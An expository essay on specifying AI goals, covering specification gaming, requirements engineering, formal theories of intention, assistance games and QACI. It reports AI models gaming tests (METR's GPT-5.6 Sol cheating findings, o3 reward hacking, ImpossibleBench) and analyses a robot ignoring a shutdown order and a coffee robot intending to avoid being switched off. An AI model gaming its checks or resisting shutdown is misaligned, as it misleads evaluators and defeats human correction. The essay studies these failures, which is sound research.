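Yudkowsky's point was that human values contain a lot of information, all of which has to go into a powerful system's goals. Someone could object that his example depends on an unusually stupid machine, since a firefighter told "get my mother out" would not blow up the building. Yudkowsky has since added a note to the essay saying that the pump was never meant as an AI, and that he wasn't claiming machines would find human values hard to understand. On this reading, a chatbot that correctly explains why nobody should blow up the building is not a counterexample.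 But it suggests that people may not have to write all the information down by hand, if they can find a way to base a system's goals on what it has already learned about human values.

The essay also assumes that the pump will satisfy an incomplete wish in a disastrous way. Such a wish could turn out well by luck, so the essay needs a further argument to show when the wish will turn out badly.

### Two plants and ten litres

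Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) made such an argument in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world, but the objective they give a robot includes only some of them. For example, a robot has 10 litres of water a day to divide between the roses and the lawn. If the roses get r litres and the lawn gets l, the owner's utility is √r + √l, so each extra litre on the same plants is worth less than the one before. The robot's objective includes only the roses.

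| Water for roses | Water for lawn | Robot's score | Owner's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 3.16 |

The robot starts in the first row. As it moves the first three litres, its score and the owner's utility both rise, so the owner might well conclude that the objective is good. After that, the robot's score keeps rising while the owner's utility falls, and by the last row the owner is worse off than at the start. The score is easy to state as a reward function, so the failure isn't caused by limits on what reward functions can express.

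The robot takes the lawn's water only because the roses can use it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimization converges, every attribute the objective leaves out ends at its lowest possible value.

That alone doesn't make the outcome bad for the owner. Their main theorem, which covers arbitrarily large losses, needs several conditions:

1. The owner always prefers more of each attribute, and the objective rewards more of each attribute it mentions.
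2. All the attributes draw on a shared limit, so that more of one eventually means less of another.
3. The robot keeps going until its score is as high as it can get, or grows without bound.
4. For every utility level u, the set of possible states with a utility of at least u is compact. Roughly, this means that if the robot pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or worse than u.
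5. At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

Given the other assumptions, the fourth condition is necessary and sufficient for a guarantee of this kind. If it holds, then for any utility level u, however low, the owner's utility ends up at or below u as long as the omitted attribute's lower bound is low enough.

The garden shows why the last two conditions matter. If the owner's utility were r + l, it would be 10 however the robot divided the water, and leaving out the lawn would do no harm. This utility violates the fourth condition, because the robot could in principle move any amount from one attribute to the other without making the owner worse off. If the owner instead has the original utility but a separate sprinkler always reserves 4 litres for the lawn, the robot stops at r = 6 and l = 4, where the owner's utility is 4.45, higher than at the start.

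In the original garden, the loss is limited because the amount of water the lawn gets can't fall below zero. If the omitted attribute were the owner's savings and the robot could borrow without limit, the loss would have no limit either.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. True utility is therefore highest, at 20, when each attribute is 5. If the designers specify only revenue and engagement, true utility rises at first, levels off and then falls. The same happens with every other pair.

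The second condition is the most open to doubt. It requires everything people value to compete for the same resources, but some valuable things support each other, as when roses shade the grass in a dry summer. The theorem also describes where optimization ends but not when the losses begin, and a designer who stops the robot after three litres does very well.

Stopping early is close to one of the remedies that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose, letting the owner keep changing the objective. At each check, the owner names the attributes with the highest ratio of added utility to added use of the shared limit. In the garden, extra water initially adds utility at a rate of about 0.35 per litre on the roses but only 0.18 on the lawn, so the owner names the roses. At 5 litres each, the ratios are equal, and the owner turns the robot off.

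This works only if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how often the owner checks. A robot that could pour away the lawn's water for a tiny gain in roses might do serious damage before the first check, and the safest policy would be never to switch it on.

The other remedy is to make the robot leave unmentioned attributes as they are. Any improvement in its score is then a real improvement, but the robot needs information about what it must not disturb, and the owner had trouble listing those things.

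An objective can also go wrong by including too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that a small reward for a means can be enough to make an agent abandon the end. Suppose the designer gives the garden robot 20 points each time it waters the roses. The robot needs a full can to do that, so the designer adds 1 point for every minute it holds one. Watering takes a minute and empties the can, and refilling takes 100 minutes. A robot that waters and refills earns about 0.2 points a minute, while one that stands still with a full can earns 1. A robot that maximizes its points will therefore stand still and let the roses die, even though the objective rewards watering them.

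### Gaming the tests

Specification gaming means satisfying an objective as written without achieving its purpose. Much of the current evidence comes from AI models that write software, because evaluators usually score them with automatic tests. These tests are formal objectives, and some models find ways to pass them without doing the intended work.

The most striking recent numbers come from METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, in its June report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR gives models software tasks and estimates their "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. It defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or by using strategies that the task disallows. Its detected rate of cheating for this model was higher than for any other public model it had evaluated with the same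 software setup. The estimated time horizon depended on how METR scored those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| count as failures | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that METR normally counts cheating as failure, but METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust. Discarding the cheating attempts leaves no data for several of the long tasks that reveal most about a capable model.

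To choose between the rows, METR had to decide which successes were genuine, and the tests could not determine that. But some cheating breaks a written rule rather than exposing an unwritten purpose. In these cases, the task explicitly disallows a strategy in prose, the model uses it anyway, and the automatic score does not check for it.

METR adds that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate isn't a fixed property of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the report before publication, though METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

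How often a model games its scoring seems to depend heavily on the setting. In June 2025, METR reported that OpenAI's o3 had gamed the scoring in about 30 percent of its runs on one set of research tasks, but in under 1 percent on a larger set of software tasks. On the research tasks, the model could usually see how the scoring worked.

ImpossibleBench, a benchmark that Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini published later in 2025, removes the need to judge individual cases. They altered tests to contradict the written instructions, so a program can pass only by violating the instructions. GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the tasks in one version. The measurement is clean but the situation is artificial, since most programmers who noticed such a contradiction would ask about it.

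### Recording the reason

Software engineers have long known that a program can meet its specification and still be useless, and some have responded by writing down the reason for the specification as well. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson set out a scheme for this in "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (1997). It separates three kinds of statement:

- The requirement R states what should be true in the world.
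- The specification S states how the machine should behave, using only events that the machine can detect or control.
- The domain assumptions W state what is true of the world whatever the machine does.

The specification is adequate if R follows logically from the other two:

W, S ⊢ R

Suppose the council installs an automatic barrier at the park's only entrance. R is that no vehicle ever hits a visitor in the park. S is that the barrier stays shut whenever its sensor detects a vehicle. W contains three assumptions:

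1. The park contains no vehicles when the barrier starts work.
2. Vehicles can enter only through the open barrier, and the sensor detects every vehicle that approaches it.
3. A vehicle can hit a visitor in the park only if the vehicle is in the park.

S and the second assumption imply that no vehicle gets in. The first assumption implies that none was inside already, and the third that no visitor gets hit. A machine can check this argument, and S now has a formal statement of its purpose.

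The answer also helps with a case that the rule got wrong. If a crane lowers the memorial truck into the park, the first assumption is no longer true and the proof fails. But the council can see from R that a weaker assumption would be enough. Only a moving vehicle can hit anyone, and a truck bolted to a plinth doesn't move. With those two facts in W, the proof only needs the park to contain no vehicle that can move. The exception for the memorial follows from the requirement, and so does an exception for an old steam engine in the playground, which nobody had mentioned. Neither exception follows from the bare predicate. This is a modest success for formal languages, because the requirement expresses enough of the rule's reason to handle an unforeseen case.

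The ambulance is a harder case because it moves and could hit somebody. Nothing in R justifies letting it in, so the council needs a second requirement, for example that every injured visitor be treated within ten minutes. If paramedics on foot need fifteen minutes to reach the far end of the park, a barrier that keeps out every vehicle violates this new requirement, but one that admits ambulances violates R unless W includes the assumption that ambulance drivers never hit anyone.

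The council could require ambulances to drive at walking pace, or accept a small risk to bystanders in return for faster treatment. The formal scheme makes the conflict visible, and a proof can show what each compromise achieves, but nothing in W, S or R determines how much risk is acceptable.

No proof can make W true, either. Jackson's example is an Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw in heavy rain in 1993. In his simplified account, the requirement was that reverse thrust should be available only when the aircraft was moving on the runway. The specification made it available only when the wheels were turning, on the assumption that wheels turn whenever an aircraft moves along a runway. On the wet surface, the wheels slid without turning properly, and the braking systems came on late even though the software did what its specification required. The aircraft overran the runway and two people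 died.

### Asking why

A requirement needs a reason too. KAOS, a method that Anne Dardenne, Axel van Lamsweerde and Stephen Fickas published in 1993, arranges goals in a graph. An engineer who asks how to achieve a goal moves down to its subgoals, and one who asks why anyone wants it moves up. Subgoals G₁ to Gₙ are a complete refinement of a goal G if, given facts about the domain,

G₁, …, Gₙ, Dom ⊨ G,

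which means that G is true whenever the subgoals and the domain facts are. The refinement must also be consistent. Engineers can write goals in temporal logic, and they stop refining when a single agent, such as a piece of software or a person, can be responsible for each subgoal.

The park's goal "no vehicle hits a visitor" could have two subgoals. The barrier software keeps out every vehicle except ambulances on a call, and the drivers of those ambulances avoid visitors. The treatment goal is a separate branch. If someone proposes an exception for ice-cream vans, an engineer can look up which goals it would threaten. In later work on KAOS, engineers also search for obstacles, conditions that would defeat a goal. One obstacle to the treatment goal is the barrier losing power while the ambulance is outside.

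The reasons behind a rule become less formal as we keep asking why. One reason to prevent vehicles from hitting visitors is to protect people's lives. Another might be to let parents allow their children to run about without watching them every second. A barrier that keeps out cars but admits galloping horses doesn't achieve that second purpose. But "without watching them every second" describes how a good afternoon feels, and any formula for it would need primitives that are as hard to define as happiness.

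KAOS allows for "soft goals" of this kind, which engineers use to compare designs even though no test can show whether a design has achieved them. Engineers stop asking why when the answers go beyond the system they are building. For example, the question of why parents should have relaxing afternoons goes beyond the design of a council's barrier.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies the safety of complex systems, made the change of language part of her method. Her "intent specifications", which she described in 2000, have five main levels:

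| Level | Contents | Park example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the system's purpose | parents can let children run about |
| 2 | design principles | keep traffic away, because drivers may not see small children |
| 3 | visible behaviour | a table showing when the barrier opens |
| 4 | design | how software and sensors divide the work |
| 5 | physical form | code and hardware |

Each level gives the reasons for the level below, and links connect the individual statements. Leveson's main example was TCAS II, a system that warns pilots of possible collisions. She used a formal language for its visible behaviour but mostly English for its purpose and principles.

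An engineer who wants to replace the barrier with a sign telling drivers to slow down can follow the link to level 2 and see that a slow driver might still not notice a toddler. No machine can verify that link, because one end is in English, but a person can read and dispute it. Some AI developers now use prose similarly, to explain to a model why it should follow a rule.

Formal languages can record part of what a rule is for. They can state that the barrier stays shut so that vehicles stay out, and that vehicles stay out so that nobody gets hit. Each "so that" is an entailment that a machine can check. The chain ends with something people want for its own sake, or with a reason nobody has managed to formalize, and engineers rely on their readers to understand it.

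### Contracts with gaps

Lawyers and economists have met the same difficulty in contracts. Real contracts are incomplete because the parties can't foresee every event, negotiating terms costs money, and courts can't enforce terms about things they can't observe. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare designing a reward function to drafting such a contract. In both cases, someone has to turn a goal into a structure that will guide another agent's behaviour, and the structure doesn't fully match the goal.

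In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that if an employer can measure one part of a job but not another, a strong reward for the measurable part can make the employer worse off, because the worker neglects the rest. A gardener paid for every rose would treat the lawn much as the robot did. The employer may do better by paying a flat wage, since most gardeners would still do some gardening out of pride, habit or a wish to keep the job. A robot designed only to maximize its reward function would have no reason to garden if its reward were the same whatever it did.

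People also use knowledge from outside a contract to fill its gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss a robot whose reward depends only on carrying boxes across a room. If somebody puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over. A human worker with an equally short contract would walk around the vase, because the worker knows that the employer would object to a broken vase and that a court or a colleague would side with the employer. Courts similarly read terms into contracts by asking what the parties would have agreed to.

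Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that a robot would need access to these shared norms as well as its reward function. A longer list of forbidden breakages would help with vases, but the worker instead works out what her employer wants, including things the employer never thought to mention.

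## Defining intention formally and pointing an objective at it

The worker who walks around the vase acts on what her employer intends as well as on her contract. A designer who wants a robot to do the same could try to define intention in a formal language, or could write an objective that refers to whatever a particular person intends and leave the robot to find out what that is.

### Intention as commitment

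Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), a work of philosophy, describes the role of intentions. Suppose a woman with a bad tooth decides to see the dentist on Tuesday at three. She now needs to work out how to get there, and she has a reason to turn down a meeting at half past two. If her bus doesn't come, she looks for a taxi. Merely wanting a healthy tooth wouldn't commit her to any of this. People can also want things they know are incompatible, but a rational person doesn't intend two things she believes she can't both do.

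Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), turned Bratman's account into a logic, partly as a specification for artificial agents. They defined intention by the conditions under which somebody may drop a goal. Their logic has operators for what a person x believes (BEL) and for what is true in every future that x has chosen to pursue (CHOOSE). "LATER φ" means that φ is false now but will be true at some point. Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, write the definition of a persistent goal roughly as follows:

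P-GOAL(x, φ) ≡ BEL(x, ¬φ) ∧ CHOOSE(x, LATER φ) ∧ BEFORE(BEL(x, φ) ∨ BEL(x, □¬φ), ¬CHOOSE(x, LATER φ))

BEFORE(α, β) means that if β ever comes true, α comes true first. So the patient believes her tooth isn't mended, has chosen a future in which it will be, and won't give up that choice until she believes the tooth is mended or never can be.

A person intends an action if they have the persistent goal of having done it immediately after believing they were about to do it. The belief condition excludes accidents. In an example from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, a man sets out to kill his uncle, gets so agitated that he loses control of his car, and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle. The man wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but did not kill him intentionally.

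The computer scientist Munindar Singh found some absurd consequences of this definition in 1992. For example, nobody can have a persistent goal that they believe they have already achieved, so a lumberjack who has just swung his axe can't intend to swing it again. Creel and colleagues solve this by attaching an expected result to each action. The second swing is meant to make a deeper cut than the first, so the lumberjack can intend both. They conclude that people should intend an action only in order to bring something about, so the formal definition of intending an action has to include what the action is for.

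*Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (Creel, 2005), the thesis behind that paper, contrasts this theory with a logic by Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff. Cohen and Levesque built intention out of belief and choice, whereas Rao and Georgeff made belief, desire and intention three separate primitives, with rules connecting them. Time branches in their logic, so each moment can have several possible futures. The Procedural Reasoning System, which Georgeff built with Amy Lansky, is based on the same three notions and was first used to detect faults on the Space Shuttle. Engineers give such a system goals and a library of plans, and an intention is a plan that the program has adopted and is carrying out.

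### The side-effect problem

A dental patient expects the treatment to hurt, but she doesn't intend the pain and would welcome an injection that prevented it. It is surprisingly hard to define intention so that it includes the mended tooth and excludes the pain.

The difficulty comes from the possible-worlds semantics of these logics. A person chooses φ if φ is true in every world compatible with her choice. Cohen and Levesque also require that she believe these worlds to be possible, since it would be irrational to pursue a future she thinks can't happen. If the treatment hurts in every world she believes possible, it also hurts in every world compatible with her choice, so in this logic she has chosen the pain.

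Cohen and Levesque answer that choosing something isn't enough for intending it. If the dentist offers the patient an injection on Monday, she stops choosing the pain, although she hasn't felt any and doesn't believe that pain is impossible. This breaks the last condition in the definition, so the pain was never a persistent goal. But if nobody mentions an injection and she expects pain until the drill starts, she keeps choosing the pain until she believes it has happened, and the pain meets every condition. Whether it counts as her persistent goal therefore depends on whether she hears about the injection. Creel and colleagues admit that a trace of the side-effect problem remains in both the original theory and their revision of it.

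Rao and Georgeff avoid the problem by relaxing the link between belief and intention. The worlds compatible with the patient's intentions may include one where the dentist mends her tooth painlessly, even if she believes there is no such world. The logic can then describe her correctly, as someone who intends the mending, believes it always hurts, and doesn't intend the pain. But it can equally well describe a patient with the same beliefs who does intend the pain. Because intention is a primitive, the rules only restrict how it combines with belief and desire, so someone still has to decide which description fits a given patient.

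### What she would do if the tooth were already mended

A more recent approach defines intention by what a person would do if some outcome no longer depended on her. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) starts with a causal model, a set of variables and equations for how each variable depends on others, and adds the person's probabilities and a utility function.

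Suppose a patient values a mended tooth at 10, the pain at −3, and the trip at −1. Going to the dentist then has a total value of 6 for her, and staying at home has a value of 0. The table shows how her choice changes when we fix an outcome in advance, so that it happens whatever she does.

| Fixed in advance | Utility of going | Utility of staying at home | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 6 | 0 | go |
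| mended tooth | 6 | 10 | stay |
| pain | 6 | −3 | go |
| mended tooth and pain | 6 | 7 | stay |

If her tooth were certain to be mended anyway, she would stay at home, so she goes in order to have it mended. If the pain were certain anyway, she would still go, so the pain isn't her reason. In the last row, both outcomes are certain and she also stays at home. She would stay even if only the mending were certain, so the pain is redundant, and the definition needs a further condition to exclude it.

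In general, a person who performs action a intends to affect the variables O if there is a set O′ that contains O and satisfies

E[u(a)] ≤ max E[u(a′, with O′ set to the values it would have under a)],

while no smaller part of O′ does. The maximum is over a chosen set of alternative actions a′. The larger set O′ allows for people who have several reasons. Someone might donate to charity to help others, to impress her friends and to reduce her tax bill, and still donate if any one of these were guaranteed. But if all three were guaranteed, she would keep her money, so she intends all three.

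Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner first identify the variables that a person intends to affect, then define the intended outcome as the best one she considers possible. By this definition, a surgeon who performs a dangerous operation to affect whether the patient lives intends the patient to survive, even if the patient dies, because survival is the best outcome he considers possible.

The result depends on which alternatives we include. In one of their examples, a man can take a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend, or one that pays the same and pleases his parents. He takes the first. The money is worth 5 to him, impressing his girlfriend 3 and pleasing his parents 2, while working itself is worth −1. If the only alternative is not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress his girlfriend. If the only alternative is the other job, he intends only to impress her, because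 he would have earned the money anyway. Both answers seem reasonable, since "Why did you take a job?" and "Why did you take that job?" are different questions.

The choice of variables matters even more. In one thought experiment, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a loop of track where it will hit one man and stop. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, the bystander intends to hit him but not to kill him, because only the collision is needed to stop the trolley. If one variable covers both, the bystander intends his death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that the second model suits someone who can't imagine the man surviving. They accept that intention depends on the model and that people may disagree about which model is right.

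Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, revise this definition to deal with luck. They describe an app that recommends videos to maximize watching time, sometimes by showing addictive ones. The app scores highest when the user happens to fall asleep with it on. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's rule about the best outcome therefore implies that the app intends the user to watch only in those cases, although it can't make anyone fall asleep. Ward and colleagues instead fix outcomes separately in each set of circumstances and ignore circumstances that aren't needed to explain the decision. On their definition, the app intends the user to watch only when its choice of video affects whether they do, which excludes the cases where the user is asleep. They also prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if its decision is a cause of that outcome in its own model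 of the world.

The definition covers means as well as ends. A robot that fetches coffee may also intend to stop people from switching it off, if it has to do that to get the coffee. If someone else guaranteed that the robot would stay on, it could skip that step.

The definition deliberately excludes side effects, however certain they are. If Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car, he doesn't intend to destroy the car. In law, however, someone who blows up a plane to collect insurance on it can be guilty of murdering the passengers, even though their deaths were no part of his reason. A machine that avoided only the harms it intended could still cause many others as side effects.

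### Testing machines for intention

The patient's behaviour provides evidence about her reasons. If she cancels her appointment after someone tells her that her tooth will be mended without a visit, she was probably going in order to have it mended. Ward and colleagues turn this into a test that doesn't require knowing an agent's utilities. An observer guarantees an outcome whatever the agent does, then checks whether the agent changes its policy. They prove that the test agrees with their original definition if the agent finds the best policy whenever an outcome is guaranteed in this way, and switches policies only when switching makes it better off.

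They apply the test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent collects a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When experimenters later put the coin directly in front of the agent, it still carried on to the end. Getting the coin therefore wasn't a sufficient reason for its behaviour. An agent trained with coins in many places did change course, so by this test it intended to get the coin. Both agents had the same reward function, and only the test showed that they had learned to pursue different things.

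Ward and colleagues also tested GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. They told it to make a user say "banana", and it began to hint at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user had already said the word, but kept hinting when the user said "apple" instead. In another conversation, a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, and GPT-4 told the user to call for help and not to self-treat. When the prompt added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this change as evidence that it had intended to get the user medical attention.

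The test gave a strange result when a user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English. GPT-4 did so, but refused when the user added, "I already know how to make C-4." Applied literally, the test implies that GPT-4 translated the instructions so that the user would know how to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or the name may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm. In either case, the added sentence did more than establish that the user would know how to make C-4.

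This is a general problem with testing language models by changing their prompts. In the table we can fix the patient's tooth without changing anything else, but any sentence added to a prompt may also change how the model interprets the rest. The researchers also ran only a few demonstrations on an old model, and had to judge for themselves when an answer had changed meaningfully.

Language models may not meet the theorem's conditions either. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), by Tom Everitt, one of Ward's co-authors, and several colleagues, estimated how well models could do the parts of a task and compared this with how well they did the whole task when told to pursue a goal. Most models did not fully use their abilities. So a model that doesn't change its behaviour when an outcome is guaranteed may just have missed a chance to do less work.

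*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises a more basic doubt by concluding that a measure of goal-directedness shows how well a formal model fits a system, not an objective property of the system. For example, a tennis player who wins in under two hours might have been trying to win, or to win in under two hours. Tests of behaviour rely on the experimenter's list of possible goals, and methods that look inside a machine rely on an interpretation of its internal states.

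The causal definitions explain formally why mending the tooth is part of the patient's purpose and the pain isn't. But we had to supply the utilities of 10, 3 and 1 and decide that the mended tooth and the pain were separate variables. The behavioural test doesn't need the utilities, but it still needs the variables. The utilities and variables are most of what a designer lacks when trying to give a machine a goal.

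### Letting the machine find out

An assistance game doesn't require the designer to write the utilities down. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell introduced the idea in 2016 under the name "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning". A person and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which depends on a quantity θ that represents what the person wants. The person knows θ, but the robot starts with a probability for each possible value and updates these probabilities as it watches the person. The designer's formal objective is thus to maximize this person's reward, whatever it is.

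For example, a man is clearing out his late mother's flat with a robot's help, and the robot finds a box of letters. There are two hypotheses about what he wants:

| Robot's action | He wants the box gone | He wants to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| take it to the dump | 10 | −40 |
| leave it alone | 0 | 0 |
| ask him, then do as he says | 9 | −1 |

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 70 percent chance that he wants the box gone. Taking it to the dump has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5, and asking has an expected value of 6, so the robot asks. A robot told only to clear the flat would have no such reason to ask.

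Now suppose that, before the robot can ask, the man puts the box by the front door. The robot's model of him implies that he would do this with probability 0.8 if he wanted the box gone, and with probability 0.02 if he wanted to keep it. By Bayes' rule, the probability that he wants it gone rises to

(0.7 × 0.8) / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.02) ≈ 0.99.

The dump is now worth about 9.5 and asking about 8.9, so the robot takes the box away without bothering him.

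The man also has a reason to make his wishes clear, because he gets more of what he wants if the robot understands him. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a person doesn't always teach the robot best by acting as he would on his own. The man might do better to label a few boxes at the start, even though he wouldn't need the labels himself.

The main objection is that the robot's model of the person may be wrong. Suppose the man puts things by the door when he wants to take them home in his car, so there is a 0.4 probability that he would put a box there even if he wanted to keep it. The correct probability that he wants the box gone is then only 0.82. Taking it to the dump is then worth about 1.2, and asking him is worth about 7.2, so a robot with the right model would have asked. The robot with the wrong model throws away his mother's letters because it is trying to give him what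 he wants.

The robot may not even stop when he tells it to. Suppose he shouts "stop" as it picks up the box, and there is no time for questions. The robot's model allows a 5 percent chance that he would shout this if he wanted the box gone, perhaps because of something else in the room, and a 95 percent chance if he wanted to keep it. The robot was initially so confident he wanted the box gone that it still assigns this a probability of 83 percent after the shout. It carries on because the expected value of doing so is about 1.5, while the value of stopping is 0. With the correct model, the probability would fall to 20 percent and the robot would stop. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) shows more generally that a robot in an assistance game may ignore an order to shut down if its programmers have made mistakes in its model or its initial probabilities.

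One reply is to give the robot more hypotheses, including some in which the man behaves oddly, and to have it learn from data how he behaves. This would help in the example, because the robot could learn that things by the door tend to end up in his car. But Armstrong and Mindermann's result that behaviour alone does not determine preferences also applies here, so the designer still has to assume something about how people's actions relate to their wishes. The man's true wish also has to be among the hypotheses. If he wants his sister to have the letters, and the robot gives this a probability of zero, no evidence will raise that probability.

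In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues built a working assistance game. They trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft without telling it what the finished house should look like, and there were more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The assistant planned its moves by predicting what the person would do and what would earn reward. People who worked with it needed significantly fewer actions to finish their houses. This answers the complaint that assistance games are too hard to solve outside toy problems. It is weaker evidence about the objection to wrong models, because every possible goal was an arrangement of blocks. The designers could therefore list the kinds of things a builder might want, which nobody can do for a man going through his mother's belongings.

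### A goal defined as somebody's answer

Another way to avoid writing down what people want is to define the goal as whatever they would choose after thinking about it for long enough. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* describes this approach, which Bostrom named, as specifying an AI's values by reference to something like what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions. Most versions are in prose. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to write one as mathematics. He is an AI safety researcher, and his construction goes roughly as follows:

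1. Record a large amount of data about a person's brain or behaviour.
2. Define H as the model that best explains the data, where simpler models count for more. H is a mathematical object that gives the person's response to any input, including inputs she never received.
3. Define an imaginary environment in which H can think for as long as she likes and use a computer of unlimited power.
4. Let U be the utility function that H eventually writes down. The AI's goal is to maximize U.

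Nobody could carry out this computation, but U is still well defined, just as a distant digit of π has a definite value before anybody calculates it. An AI could guess at U and improve its guesses over time. The definition uses only mathematical primitives and a long string of recorded data, with no term for happiness or anything else that people care about. The person in step 3 defines happiness, and she has far more time to do it than any programmer.

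Christiano claimed only that, as far as he knew, this was the first precise specification of a goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He did not consider it an adequate way to control an AI.

Every step of the construction is open to doubt. Somebody who thinks alone for a million years might go mad, or come to care about things that would horrify her today. Supporters can reply that she could create company for herself, or set up safeguards before she began. The harder objection, to step 2, is that many models fit any finite recording. The simplest one might describe the recording equipment as well as the person, or match her on ordinary inputs but behave quite differently on the strange inputs of step 3. U would then reflect the output of an inaccurate model instead of her considered opinion.

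The formula is also very hard to check. The owner of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot could read its objective and at least notice that it left out the lawn. The formula might specify exactly the right outcomes, but nobody could tell by reading it.

### Finding one person in the universe

Tamsin Leake, who founded the research organisation Orthogonal, proposed a similar scheme called the question-answer counterfactual interval, or QACI, that avoids modelling a brain directly. A person saves a file of random data, the "question". Over a period such as a week, the person writes a second file, the "answer". Both files go into the AI's formal goal as plain strings of data. The goal then depends on what the second file would have contained if the first had contained something else.

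For instance, the replacement question could be a request for a utility function for the AI to maximize. A week is too short to write one, but the person in the imagined week could answer with a new question for another imagined week and pass on her notes. A long chain of such weeks would give her something like Christiano's unlimited time, although each version of her would live through only a normal week in her own office.

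The AI would have to find the two files in a mathematical description of the whole universe, with no labels for computers or people. *the QACI alignment plan*, an index of Orthogonal's posts, calls this the "blob location problem". *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* proposes splitting a possible world into the question file and everything else. Each split, or "carving", includes one function that extracts the file from other worlds in the same way and another that replaces it with different data. According to the sketch, a carving would return garbage "the immense majority of the time" when applied to other worlds, but the hope is that the successful cases will outweigh the noise.

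Suppose one carving in a thousand works, and all the working ones give the same answer. If the failures are spread evenly over a billion possible answers, each wrong answer gets a weight of about one in a billion, far less than the right answer's one in a thousand. But if one percent of the carvings return an empty file, the empty file outweighs the right answer. The hope is reasonable only if the failures have nothing in common, and nobody has shown this for QACI.

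*Orthogonal's formal-goal alignment theory of change* replies to the worry that pointing at anything in the physical world is too hard. Telling an AI to maximize diamonds would require a definition of diamonds that remained correct whatever physics turned out to be. QACI only needs to locate pieces of data causally connected to a person, which should be easier. This seems right for locating the data, since a long random file is much easier to recognise than a diamond, let alone a happy person. It helps less with working out what the person would have written in an imaginary week.

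In *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*, Leake and Persson wrote out the mathematics and believed they had filled in most of the critical details, but they did not produce software that could run it. Orthogonal's plan also requires a separate invention, an AI that takes a formal goal as input and chooses actions to achieve it. Neither Christiano's construction nor QACI has led to a working system.

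### What a person's values refer to

Assistance games, Christiano's construction and QACI all assume that once a machine has found the right person, it can tell what her values are about. John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, questioned this in *The Pointers Problem*. He argued that people's values depend mostly on latent variables, which people infer rather than observe directly. Someone who wants her friends to be happy cares about their actual happiness, although she sees only their faces. She can also care about people she will never meet, and her behaviour may provide no evidence of this.

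Suppose an AI shows a woman pictures of possible worlds and asks her to rank them. In some of these worlds, a genocide is happening in a distant country. She gives a low rank to the worlds where she sees mass graves on the news, but she doesn't notice the genocides that nobody reported. The AI may learn that she prefers genocides to stay out of the news. It would then have learned what affects her estimate of how good a world is, but she cares about how good the world actually is.

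The obvious remedy is to make the objective depend on the actual values of the latent variables in a person's model of the world, but these variables may not correspond to anything real. Wentworth asks what an AI should do for someone who values the happiness of ghosts. She wants the ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are. If the AI uses her model of the world, it will make bad predictions. If it uses its own, better model, which has no variable for ghosts, part of her utility function has no input.

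Ghosts are an extreme case, but everyone's model of the world is wrong in places. The same problem may affect, to some degree, the widow who wants her late husband to be at peace, the patient who wants "good energy" in the treatment room and the investor who wants to own something with "real value".

Wentworth's own research aims at a partial solution. In the AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), he discussed the hypothesis that very different minds will arrive at many of the same high-level concepts because the world makes some concepts useful. For example, a tree is a pattern that recurs in many places, and looking at one tree tells an observer a lot about others. An alien could notice this too, so the word "tree" probably refers to something a machine could find for itself.

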